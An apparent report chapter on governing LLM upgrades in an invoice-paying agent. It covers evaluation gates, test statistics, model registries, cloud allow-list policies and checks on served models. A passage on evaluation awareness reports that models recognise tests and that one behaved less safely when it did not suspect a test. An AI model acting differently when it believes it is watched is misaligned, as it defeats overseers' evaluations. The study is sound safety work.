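The first tests are offline. The candidate runs in the company's real harness on stored invoices, with test copies of the payment system and the supplier database, so nothing it does reaches a supplier. Offline tests are easy to repeat and can include forged invoices, which rarely arrive in practice, but they only cover situations someone has already seen or imagined.

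In shadow running, the candidate receives a copy of the live traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a passive stage in which the new system logs what it would have done while the old one still acts. Staff can then check the invoices on which the two models disagree, though this won't reveal mistakes that both models make. If the company handles 200 invoices a day and the models disagree on 4% of them, staff have eight decisions a day to check.

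A planner is harder to shadow than a reviewer. A shadow planner can actually look up purchase orders, but it mustn't email a supplier, so the harness has to intercept the message. The planner then never gets a reply, so the rest of its run shows little about how it would have handled the invoice.

Shadow running also sends suppliers' bank details to the new model's provider, so any legal approval has to come before it starts. The handbook of GitLab, a developer software company, sets a 30-day notice period before a new company may host models for GitLab's customer-facing features.

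The next step is a limited release, often called a canary, in which the new model makes a small share of the real decisions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which is about changes to prompts, recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24–48 hours and returning to the old one immediately if quality falls. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests a similar share and says offline tests aren't enough because a change can do well on a curated set of documents and still do worse on the rare ones that arrive in real use.

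Two days is too short for the invoice company. With a 10% share, the new reviewer would see 40 invoices in that time. If it wrongly approves 1% of invoices, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 33%. Even then, the supplier who should have received the money might not complain for weeks. The company needs a longer trial, with a person checking each payment before it goes out, because switching back to the old model doesn't recover the money. Little research exists to guide the choice of length. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged release comes from ordinary software, and that few people have formally studied how well it works for models whose inputs are changing.

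After full release, the company keeps the old version ready in case it has to roll back. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) advises rolling back the whole configuration, since an old model may depend on old embeddings or data formats. The invoice company would also restore the old prompts, and would need a rule for invoices that the new planner has half finished. It should rehearse the rollback before the provider retires the old model.

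### What a model has to do to pass

Chishti and colleagues, whose small trial of Claude models was mentioned earlier, propose a gate with three parts. A production contract states how the model must behave in the application, with measurable limits. A test suite groups the tests by risk, so that a good result in one group can't hide a bad result in another. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update for review if any result breaks a limit.

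Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. Its database code must pass more than 95% of the tests, including some mandatory ones. All of its structured output must follow the required format, and its code must have no security violations.

A contract for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Role | Requirement | Limit | If the model misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Gets the account number and amount right | At most 3 points below the old model | Block |
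| Planner | Checks for duplicates before proposing a payment | Every test run | Block |
| Reviewer | Rejects forged changes of bank details | No approvals in 299 cases | Block |
| Reviewer | Approves legitimate but unusual invoices | At most 3 points below the old model | A person decides |
| All | Answers in a form the harness can read | Every test run | Block |

Chishti and colleagues sorted the 25 prompts into three groups and ran them by hand. They acknowledge that they chose the limits by intuition. The grouping was useful because it showed that login and database functions mostly stayed stable from one Claude model to another, while tasks with structured output changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. But each group had only about eight prompts, each run at most five times, for a maximum of about 40 runs per group. A model with no security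 violations in 40 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 7%, so a trial of this size can't show that a model meets a limit of zero.

A gate also has to deal with missing results. If it averaged only the scores it had, it could pass a model because the hardest tests failed to run. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that their consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from company documents. It has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. If a test crashes or an AI judge returns a malformed score, the case goes to a person.

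There is little evidence on how many bad releases gates prevent. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports on one gate used for more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. No version that passed the gate was later rolled back. Even if all 20 had passed, that record would be consistent with a true rollback rate of up to 14%, and the study did not compare these releases with any made without the gate.

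### How many runs a comparison needs

A gate can either block a model when tests show that it is worse, or block it until tests show that it is good enough. The first rule rewards bad testing, because a company that runs very few tests will almost never find a statistically significant loss.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare two kinds of gate in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, a new model is truly 20 points worse than the old one, the company tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the tests are so few that the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points. A gate that blocks only on significant evidence of harm would release this model 56% of the time. A gate that requires evidence that the result is acceptable would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

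The second kind of gate uses a non-inferiority test. The company first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest loss it would accept. The new model passes only if the whole plausible range for its true loss lies below the margin. If both models succeed at a rate $p$, the number of runs needed for each model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5%, so a model exactly at the margin passes 5% of the time. $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842 for a power of 80%, so a model exactly as good as the old one passes 80% of the time. With a success rate of 90% and a margin of 3 points, $n$ is about 1,240 runs per model.

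The invoice company has 300 test invoices. At the same error rates, that is enough for a margin of about 6 points, so a new extractor that gets an extra 6 invoices in 100 wrong would still have a small chance of passing. Halving the margin requires four times as many runs.

Running both models on the same invoices reduces the number of invoices needed, because an invoice that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the invoices, about 690 invoices are enough for a 3-point margin.

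Losses within the margin also add up over time. If five upgrades each lose 3 points and still pass, the agent ends up 15 points worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every new model with one fixed reference, or limiting the total loss.

Even a more careful gate makes many wrong decisions when the test set is small. The gate from Zeloni and colleagues calculates the probability that a new version is more than 3 points worse and sends the version to a person if that probability is at least 40%. In simulations, it promoted 33% of versions that were truly 5 points worse when it used 20 test cases, and 22% when it used 200. It also held back 49% of unchanged versions with 20 cases and 24% with 200. This gate did better than comparing the two scores alone, but 200 cases are too few to reliably detect a 5-point loss.

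### Rare violations and many checks

Some mistakes matter at rates far below 3%. If a reviewer approves forged bank details 1% of the time, the chance that it approves none of 299 forged invoices is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. A clean record on 299 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

The 1% limit applies only to forgeries like those in the test, and a fraudster who can try repeatedly will look for a kind that works. The test can also block good models. A reviewer with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. The company could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but it would then need 473 cases to support the same limit.

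Adding checks also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a gate runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting harm. A model that is no worse than the old one then has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

The usual correction requires stronger evidence from each check, for example by dividing the 5% by 20. This reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a candidate that was slightly beyond the accepted loss on one group of tasks. A gate that tested for significant harm released the candidate in 93% of trials when there was only one group, and in 99.7% when there were 32 groups and the correction was applied. The non-inferiority gate released it in under 3% of trials in both cases.

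Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction when a model has to pass every check. A model that is unacceptable in one area has at most a 5% chance of passing the check for that area, however many other checks there are. But requiring a model to pass every check makes good models more likely to be rejected. If an equally good model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that 1% to 80% would take roughly 3,100 runs per model for each check. It is probably better to let only a handful of checks block a release and have a person judge the results of the rest.

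When the company tests many candidates, it must correct for their number. In another simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian put 100 slightly unacceptable candidates through the same test and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials without the correction and in 3% with it. An engineer creates the same problem by adjusting the prompt and rerunning the gate until the candidate passes. The company can avoid this by choosing and adjusting the candidate on one set of invoices, then testing it once on another.

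### Repeated runs are not new tasks

If the company reached 1,240 runs by testing 124 invoices ten times each, the result would look more precise than it is, because ten runs of one invoice mostly show how the model handles that invoice.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

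$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{q}{MN},$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and $q$ measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the true uncertainty.

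How much repeated runs help depends on how consistent the agent is. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so the repeats added almost nothing. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 every time, never solved 83, and had mixed results on the other 35.

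Other agents' scores vary a lot between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. On three tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained only 39% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from repeated runs of the same configuration. A company can find out how much its own agent varies by running the same few dozen invoices several times.

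Repeating a test is worth the money when the company needs consistent results on a particular case. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. The invoice company needs pass^k, because a later correct attempt doesn't undo a wrong payment. A planner that handles one supplier's invoices correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

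### Counting the tests for the invoice agent

Suppose the company is considering three new models for each of its three roles. It uses its 300 old test invoices to choose one model per role, then puts only the chosen models through the gate, using fresh invoices.

| Purpose | What has to run | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a candidate for each role | 3 models × 3 roles × 300 invoices | 2,700 |
| Compare the chosen model with the old one | 2 models × 3 roles × 1,240 invoices | 7,440 |
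| Look for serious violations | 1 model × 3 roles × 299 cases | 897 |
| Compare the whole agent, old and new | 2 versions × 1,240 invoices | 2,480 |
| Total | | 13,517 |

The last comparison is necessary because the roles affect one another. A new extractor may write dates in a form that the new planner misreads, even if both did well when tested separately.

A fallback for the reviewer adds another 1,539 runs for its own quality comparison and violation tests. The number of runs grows faster if the company tests every combination of models. If each role has one main model and one fallback, the agent can run in eight combinations, and testing each on 1,240 invoices takes 9,920 runs. The company could instead test the usual combination fully and the others on a smaller set, or stop the agent when more than one role is on its fallback.

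The model calls may cost less than the human work. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call with 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output costs 3.6 cents. If a run of the whole agent takes six calls and each of the other runs takes one, the tests in the table need about 26,000 calls at a total cost of about $930, though long reasoning could multiply that cost several times. Writing and checking the 897 violation cases at 15 minutes each would take about 224 hours, or nearly six weeks for one person. The company can reuse many of these cases for the next model if it doesn't use them to tune prompts.

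### Is the gate worth the cost and delay?

Agents that do long tasks cost far more to test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5–15 per run, costs $25,000–75,000. But the paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, about 3 cents each, so the cost of a gate depends mostly on what the agent does.

Sequential testing can reduce the cost. The company checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough, using stopping thresholds that account for the repeated checks. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments with his own tool. His gate can also return "inconclusive", which means that the company needs more runs.

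GitLab aims to finish its validation report within five business days for a model from an existing supplier and 15 for a new one. It also has an urgent route for open-source models. The first two days go to a short set of prompts and the supplier's terms, the next two to full benchmarks, and the fifth to a go/no-go decision. GitLab's handbook doesn't give the actual times. If the targets are realistic, a gate takes up a small part of the roughly six weeks it takes for half the use of a typical model on Vercel's gateway to move elsewhere. A gate is too slow for an emergency like the suspension of Fable 5, when the company would need a second model that had already passed.

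A gate with too few tests can also reject good models. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang, Wu and Qian had only 35–37 test examples per digit. Their non-inferiority gate rejected every candidate, including some that were more accurate on average than the old model. A company whose gate rejected every candidate would keep its old model until the provider retired it.

### What the tests leave out

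No test suite covers everything an agent may meet. Chishti and colleagues note that ordinary software testing has established ways to measure coverage, but there is no agreed way to measure it for requests in natural language. In IT Brew, the Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri gives the example of a pricing agent that reads its prompt differently after a model change and sells 10,000 items at an unexpected price. A gate might miss that, but a rule in the harness that rejects unusual prices would stop it. The invoice company should likewise limit large payments and payments to new accounts in code, whichever model is running.

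Tests also lose value when they leak. Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data. A company's private tests leak less noticeably, as engineers read the failures and adjust the prompt until those particular invoices pass. Testing on new invoices solves much of this problem, and shadow running supplies them every day.

A model may also recognise a test while taking it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident, reported by Anthropic in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Newer closed models did better than older ones from the same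 company. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the study measures whether they can recognise tests, not whether they would think about it unprompted or act differently.

Evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test with simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. This could mean that it behaves better when it suspects a test, or that the more obviously dangerous tasks also look more like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in an evaluation but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

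Experiments that change a model's reasoning come closer to showing whether stated suspicion of a test causes the model to answer differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two such experiments with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated suspicion had little effect on the answers of open-weight models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Looking for such statements may not be enough, because training a model on descriptions of evaluations can make it score as safer even if it never mentions a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

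The invoice company can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real invoices, with the live system prompt and realistic tool results. Shadow running is better still, because the reviewer receives exactly what it would in real use. Staff can add forged invoices to the shadow traffic, since approvals there don't trigger payments.

### When the judge is also a model

Code can check an account number, but many gates use another language model to judge things like whether a reviewer's explanation fits the invoice, and that model needs testing too. Zeloni and colleagues had two older OpenAI models judge whether 1,200 answers contained claims that the source documents didn't support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4.1 nano would rank them correctly about 60% of the time and GPT-4o about 78%. GPT-4o's figure ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on questions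 from experts. GPT-4.1 nano's scores were always correctly formatted and came with plausible explanations, so nothing in its output showed that it was barely better than guessing.

Replacing the judge can change the results even when the agent stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals. The new judge gave one score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A gate using this judge would still have decided on every model, but the scores would no longer have distinguished good work from bad.

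Zeloni and colleagues therefore require at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently before a judge's scores can influence an important decision, and they repeat the check whenever the judge's model changes. The labelled cases also help explain a sudden fall in scores. If the judge now scores the same old answers differently, the judge has changed. If those scores are stable, the agent or the incoming invoices have probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops statistical tests for telling a changed system from a changed judge, and tries them on judges given a smaller model or a stricter scoring prompt. For the invoice company, the simplest precaution is to pin the judge's snapshot and never change the judge and the reviewer in the same week.

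## What does a registry of approved models record, and how is it enforced?

A model registry lists the approved model versions, the role each one may fill and the evidence behind each approval. An evaluation gate approves one model version for one role in one version of the harness, and the deployer has to record that approval in the registry, where the agent's software can check it. Without the registry, the next engineer who edits the configuration sees only a model name.

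Cloud companies also use the term "model registry" for a different product. Google Cloud's Model Registry stores models that customers have trained or imported. A customer can label one version "default" and deploy whichever version has that label. Customers can store a model there without anyone having approved it for use.

### What an entry contains

FINOS's *Approved-model registry and lifecycle* lists the contents of a registry as metadata, version information, configuration parameters and usage constraints. For the invoice company's planner, an entry might look like this:

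| Field | Entry for the planner | Why the company records it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Planner in the invoice agent | The tests didn't cover extraction or review |
| Version | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | An alias could move to an untested model |
| Provider and region | Anthropic's API, United States | Another service may run the same model differently |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, one tool call at a time | A changed default can change the agent's behaviour |
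| Harness | Release 48, with a hash of its code, prompts and tool descriptions | The evidence comes from this harness |
| Permitted data | Invoice fields, bank details and purchase orders | Legal approval covers only these |
| Evidence | Gate run 212: at most 3 points worse than the old planner on 1,240 invoices; a duplicate check in every run | An auditor can look up the results |
| Owner and approver | Accounts payable owns the agent; the risk manager approved the model on 16 November 2026 | The engineer who proposed the model can't also approve it |
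| Status and expiry | Approved until 14 February 2027 | Old evidence becomes a weaker guide to new invoices |
| Permitted fallback | `us.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6` on Amazon Bedrock, under its own entry | An outage shouldn't bring in an untested model |

A hash is a short code computed from a set of files, and it changes if anyone edits one of them. Software can use it to check whether the running harness is the one the company tested.

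FINOS's draft controls for multi-agent systems require the registry to pin an explicit, immutable version of every model in production. If the provider's version changes, the new version must be re-approved before anyone uses it. Both rules apply at all four of the draft's sensitivity levels.

Some clouds keep the version in a separate setting. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a deployer creates a named deployment of a model and sets it to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. With either of the first two settings, the planner's model could change without a new approval. If the upgrade happens at expiry, the company also can't return to the old version.

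The region field may need several values. In Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for calling models, the `us.` at the start of the fallback's name marks a profile that spreads requests over several US regions. According to Amazon's *How inference works in Amazon Bedrock*, a request sent through this kind of profile can go to any of its regions, including ones the customer never opted in to. If the company's lawyers approved only one region, this fallback would violate their condition.

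The evidence can cover more than answer quality. GitLab's validation report compares a new model's response times with those of the current model, including the slowest 5% and 1% of responses. It rates the new model's cost as similar to the current model's, two to five times as much, or more than five times as much. It also records the legal team's decision and any conditions. The team that builds a feature supplies the test data and is responsible for the feature's quality, while a central team checks the technical requirements.

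These fields are easier to fill in if the provider cooperates. FINOS advises institutions to secure contract terms that include detailed release notes, advance notice of new and retiring versions, and the right to stay on a chosen version for a reasonable time. It also suggests asking for a way to test new versions before committing to them. A small customer of a large provider probably can't negotiate such terms and would have to choose a provider whose standard terms include them.

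### From proposed to retired

The status field changes over the life of the entry. The invoice company could use six states:

| State | What the model may do | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Nothing | Someone fills in the fields and starts the tests |
| Testing | Process stored invoices and copies of live traffic | It passes or fails the gate |
| Limited | Make a small share of real decisions, while a person checks each payment | The trial ends |
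| Approved | Fill its role | The approval expires, something in the entry changes or a successor replaces it |
| Suspended | Nothing | It passes new tests, or the company gives it up |
| Retired | Nothing, but the company keeps the record | |

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar system built on AWS. Its registry holds whole agents instead of models, and an agent moves from draft to approved, published, deprecated and retired. To leave the draft state, an agent must score at least 0.90 for correctness and 0.90 for choosing and using tools, among other thresholds. To be published, it must keep meeting the thresholds over several rounds of tests, and a person must sign off. A new model version gets a separate record linked to the old one. If the new version fails, the old one continues unaffected.

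A published agent needs retesting at least every seven days. If it misses that deadline, software runs the tests and marks the agent as deprecated if it fails. Kang and Wang put the cost of four rounds a month at $2.10 per agent, but each round has only five prompts. An agent that answers 80% of such prompts correctly would get all five right about a third of the time, so passing a weekly round is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

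Their trial covered six agents and 30 calls, and they describe it as a check of the architecture, not a benchmark. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the limit of 0.90, but the results list it as passing. Software should therefore set each entry's status by comparing the stored scores with the limits, so that nobody can record a pass by mistake.

Two of Kang and Wang's rules would work badly for the invoice company. A new version replaces the old one only if its overall quality score is higher, so a cheaper model of equal quality could never replace the current one. A deprecated agent has a grace period before it retires, 30 days in their example. Since an agent can be deprecated because its scores have fallen below the limit, one that has just failed its tests could keep working for a month. The rules also allow an emergency return to draft for harmful output or a data breach.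 A reviewer that starts approving forged invoices should return to draft this way or go straight to a suspended state like the one in the table.

### Looking up a model before each call

With a registry in place, the planner's code no longer needs to contain a model name. It passes its role to a function that finds the approved version and makes the call:

```
call_model(role, data_type, request):
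    entry = registry.get(role)

    if entry is missing
       or entry.status not in ("limited", "approved")
       or today > entry.expiry
       or entry.harness_hash != hash(running_harness)
       or data_type not in entry.permitted_data:
        return REFUSED

    answer = send(entry.provider, entry.version, entry.settings, request)
    log(invoice, role, entry.id,
        requested = entry.version, reported = answer.model)

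    if answer.model != entry.version
       and not approved_fallback(entry, answer.model):
        return HELD
    return answer
```

The function refuses a call unless every check succeeds, so an unknown role or a forgotten expiry date stops the agent. The checks before the call also keep data away from an unapproved model. When the check after the call runs, the provider has already received the supplier's bank details, but the check can still stop the payment.

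Refusing by default means that payments stop if the registry goes down. The company could let the harness keep a copy of the registry for an hour to get through short outages, but a suspended model could then stay in use for up to an hour.

The log should record both the requested model name and the reported one. The company needs the reported name to detect a fallback, and the requested name to tell whether an engineer changed the registry or the provider switched models. If the company learns that a model has a fault, it can use both names to find every invoice that model handled, unless the reported name is false.

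*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a fuller log for agents at financial institutions. The log records the tools the agent called, what they returned and the final output. Nobody can alter earlier records unnoticed, and model-risk staff can read them without going through the business team that runs the agent. The paper suggests keeping the log as long as the institution's other model-risk records, typically seven years. The log stores only a hash of the input, but the tool results would still contain suppliers' bank details, so the company would have to restrict who can read them.

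### Where the company can enforce the list

The lookup function protects only the calls that go through it. A company can also enforce its list of approved models outside the agent's code, and each enforcement point has a different weakness.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Role, harness version, data and expiry | An edit to the code, or a tool that makes its own model calls |
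| Gateway | The requested and reported names for every agent | A direct call to the provider with another key |
| Credentials | Who may call a provider, and sometimes which model | A forgotten key, or an engineer's personal account |
| Cloud organisation policy | Which models the company's cloud accounts may use | Another provider, a second endpoint or an override lower in the organisation |
| Network egress (the outside addresses that the agent can reach) | Which providers the agent can contact | An unapproved model at an approved address, or a tool supplier that calls a model from its own servers |

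These controls work best together. If only the gateway holds the provider keys and the network blocks all other routes to the providers, a direct call written into the planner fails because it has neither a key nor a connection. The gateway still can't detect whether the planner is calling the reviewer's model unless each role uses its own credentials.

Cloud policies are useful because an application team usually can't change them, but the default is often to allow everything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (October 15, 2025) announced that customers no longer had to enable each model manually. Models from most providers became available at once in all commercial regions, though Anthropic's still required a one-time form. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the page where customers used to enable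 models is gone and that the permission controlling it no longer has any effect. A company that used that page as its list of approved models had to replace it with a policy.

A policy can block a model on Amazon Bedrock by denying `bedrock:InvokeModel`, the action that runs the model. AWS's *Request access to models* warns that removing an employee's permission to subscribe to a model doesn't block the first call, because Bedrock starts the subscription automatically, and calls may succeed for up to 15 minutes while it does so. Deleting the model's agreement doesn't block the model either, because the next call creates the agreement again.

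AWS recommends denying every model except those on an approved list, because a list of banned models would need an update with each new release. One of its sample policies exempts a dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fixes the version, and any model whose name begins with `amazon.nova-`, which would include future models that nobody has tested.

Even a well-written list of approved models can miss an endpoint. Bedrock has a second endpoint, and AWS gives it separate permissions that begin with `bedrock-mantle`. A rule that restricts only `bedrock:` actions doesn't cover calls to the second endpoint, so an agent with permission for both could still reach an unapproved model. Likewise, AWS advises customers who want to stop all use of Bedrock access keys to deny one action for each endpoint.

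Google Cloud's equivalent is an organisation policy called `vertexai.allowedModels`, which also allows every model until someone sets it, according to *Control access to Model Garden models*. An administrator lists models one by one, up to 500 entries, and can separately allow calling, deploying and tuning each model. The policy applies to everyone in a project, so it can't allow different models for the planner and the reviewer if they share one. Someone with the right permission in a project can override the policy it inherits. The policy doesn't cover models in Google's own Model Registry, so the list wouldn't stop a team from putting a tuned model into service.

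Azure's built-in policy can include the version number in each approved entry. To test the policy, Microsoft recommends waiting at least 15 minutes after setting it and then trying to deploy a model that isn't on the list. If the deployment succeeds, the administrator may have chosen "Audit", which only reports violations, instead of "Deny". The policy also covers routers, so a developer who sets one up can include only approved models, according to Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy*.

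The Azure policy acts when someone creates or changes a deployment, while the AWS rule acts on each call. If the invoice company removed its planner's model from the list on AWS, the planner's next calls would fail. On Azure, the existing deployment would keep serving requests until someone deleted or changed it, and a dashboard could take up to 24 hours to mark it as non-compliant. To stop a dangerous model quickly on Azure, a company should therefore suspend it at the gateway first.

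None of these three policies has a field for the harness version or the test results. The company can generate the cloud policy from the registry automatically to keep the two lists the same, but the lookup function has to do the finer checks. FINOS also calls for regular audits of whether production systems use the approved versions, which would catch a policy that someone has overridden.

### Should a new version stop the agent?

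FINOS's draft has no procedure for a version change that has already happened. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a strict one. In their design, an agent may run only while the registry lists it as validated. When the provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the company suspends the agent immediately and reinstates it only after it passes its tests again. The design sorts agents into three risk tiers based on the harm they could do, their autonomy and their tools. Agents in the top two tiers get no waivers, and an agent that pays invoices on its own would probably be in one of those tiers.

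Their first reason is that the provider's release happens outside the company's own change process, so that process wouldn't catch it, even though the old evidence came from a different model. Their second reason is more technical: their system monitors an agent by comparing its reasoning with a baseline from earlier, validated runs, and a new model makes that baseline meaningless. Many deployers couldn't use this kind of monitoring anyway, because most hosted services don't return the raw reasoning, but the first reason doesn't depend on it.

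Suspension interrupts service, and people who lose a service look for ways around the rule. GitLab's five-day target for existing suppliers gives a rough idea of the delay, although GitLab measures its turnaround only for open-source models because it can't control how fast providers respond. At 200 invoices a day, the invoice company would have 1,000 invoices waiting after five days, and 3,000 after the 15 days GitLab targets for new suppliers. Somebody under pressure to pay invoices might put a personal key into a script, and the company would then be using an untested model with no log. Kang and Wang acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own system, where human sign-off causes delay and low-risk changes have no faster route.

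Narayanan and Nagaraj's evidence doesn't settle whether a strict rule would work for version changes. They simulated 17 agents, with random numbers in place of a language model's reasoning. When one agent failed its tests, the system blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. That is a good result for a fault in a single agent, but a version change could affect many agents that share a model. If all 17 used the same one, a strict rule would stop all of them on the same day.

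How much the strict rule disrupts an agent's work depends mostly on whether the company pins its models. A new release doesn't change what a pinned agent runs, so there is no reason to suspend it. But the alias `chat-latest` moved four times in 2026, and with five working days of tests after each move, an agent using that name would have been out of service for 20 of roughly 110 working days. The strict rule therefore gives companies a strong reason to pin their models. For a pinned agent, a changed version name is a sign that something unexpected has happened, and stopping the agent to find out what is usually worth a short delay.

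The company also has to notice the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj would check the provider's current version hourly for the riskiest agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the rest, so a low-risk agent could run on a new model for a week before anyone knew. The lookup function would catch the change on the first call if the response gives the new name.

The harm from waiting also differs between agents. An invoice due in 30 days can usually wait a week, but a customer with a failed payment needs help sooner. Where a delay would do more harm, the company could reduce the agent's autonomy instead of stopping it. Narayanan and Nagaraj rate autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. After an unexpected version change, the invoice agent could drop to level 1 and keep preparing payments for a person to release. At five minutes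 per payment, 200 payments a day would take about 17 hours of staff time, or a full working day for two people.

They already accept a gentler response when an agent's reasoning drifts slightly from its baseline. A person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working, and the company takes it offline only if the drift is large or the review isn't finished within a time limit, which ranges from two days for the riskiest agents to 14 for the least risky. They argue that a single threshold would cause either many needless shutdowns or slow detection. Much the same argument could apply to version changes, since most are harmless to any given agent. But most of the old evidence still applies after a slight drift, whereas the company has little evidence about a new model, so human review after a version change should cover every payment, not just a sample.

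### Exceptions that end by themselves

A company sometimes needs to use a model that hasn't passed its tests, for example when the planner's provider has an outage and the approved fallback also fails. If the registry offers no legitimate way to do so, the engineer on call may bypass it.

A time-limited exception is a temporary registry entry for an untested model, with tighter conditions than a normal approval. The invoice company could allow `gpt-5.6-sol` as the planner until 18:00 on Monday. The entry would record the reason and the manager who accepted the risk. It would limit payments to accounts the company has paid before and require a person to release each payment. The calls would go through the usual lookup function, so the log would record which invoices the untested model had handled.

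The exception's end time matters because people can forget to undo emergency changes, such as the switch from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The lookup function starts rejecting calls at 18:00 on Monday whether or not anyone remembers. The credentials can expire too, since AWS lets an organisation block the creation of Bedrock keys that last longer than a set number of days. If the outage continues, a manager has to approve an extension, preferably someone more senior than whoever approved the original exception.

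An exception shouldn't waive every check. GitLab's urgent process still includes legal review, and a team that requests the process accepts that the lawyers may reject a model that has passed the technical tests. The invoice company could skip the comparison with the old planner for a weekend but still refuse to send bank details to a provider it has no contract with.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's ban on waivers would rule out even this exception for a high-risk agent, so staff would have to process the weekend's invoices by hand. That is unpleasant but possible at 200 invoices a day, and some companies may prefer it to debating exceptions on a Friday night. Companies with too many invoices to process by hand can at least count their exceptions. If the planner needs one every month, the company should put a second planner from a different provider through the evaluation gate.

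## How can a deployer check which model the provider is serving?

A deployer can't use a registry to check whether the model name in a response is true. A deployer who doubts the name needs evidence that is harder to fake. The answers provide some, because different models produce different patterns of text, but cryptography and hardware provide stronger evidence.

### The question as a hypothesis test

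A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer rarely identifies it. The deployer has to collect many answers from the service and compare them with answers from the approved model, which act as the reference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* writes the claim that the provider is honest as a null hypothesis:

$$H_0: P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

$P_{spec}$ again describes the approved model's answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}$ describes the service's. A test rejects $H_0$ if chance alone would produce a difference this large less than, say, 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it rejects $H_0$ when the service differs from the approved model.

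$H_0$ concerns only the answers, so it becomes false if a provider adds a hidden instruction to every request, even though the approved weights are still running.

What a test can show also depends on where the reference answers come from.

| What the company buys | Possible reference | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model hosted by another company | A copy that the invoice company runs itself | The service departs from the published model |
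| Claude through a reseller | Anthropic's own API | The reseller's service departs from Anthropic's |
| Claude from Anthropic | Earlier answers from the same API | The service has changed since then |

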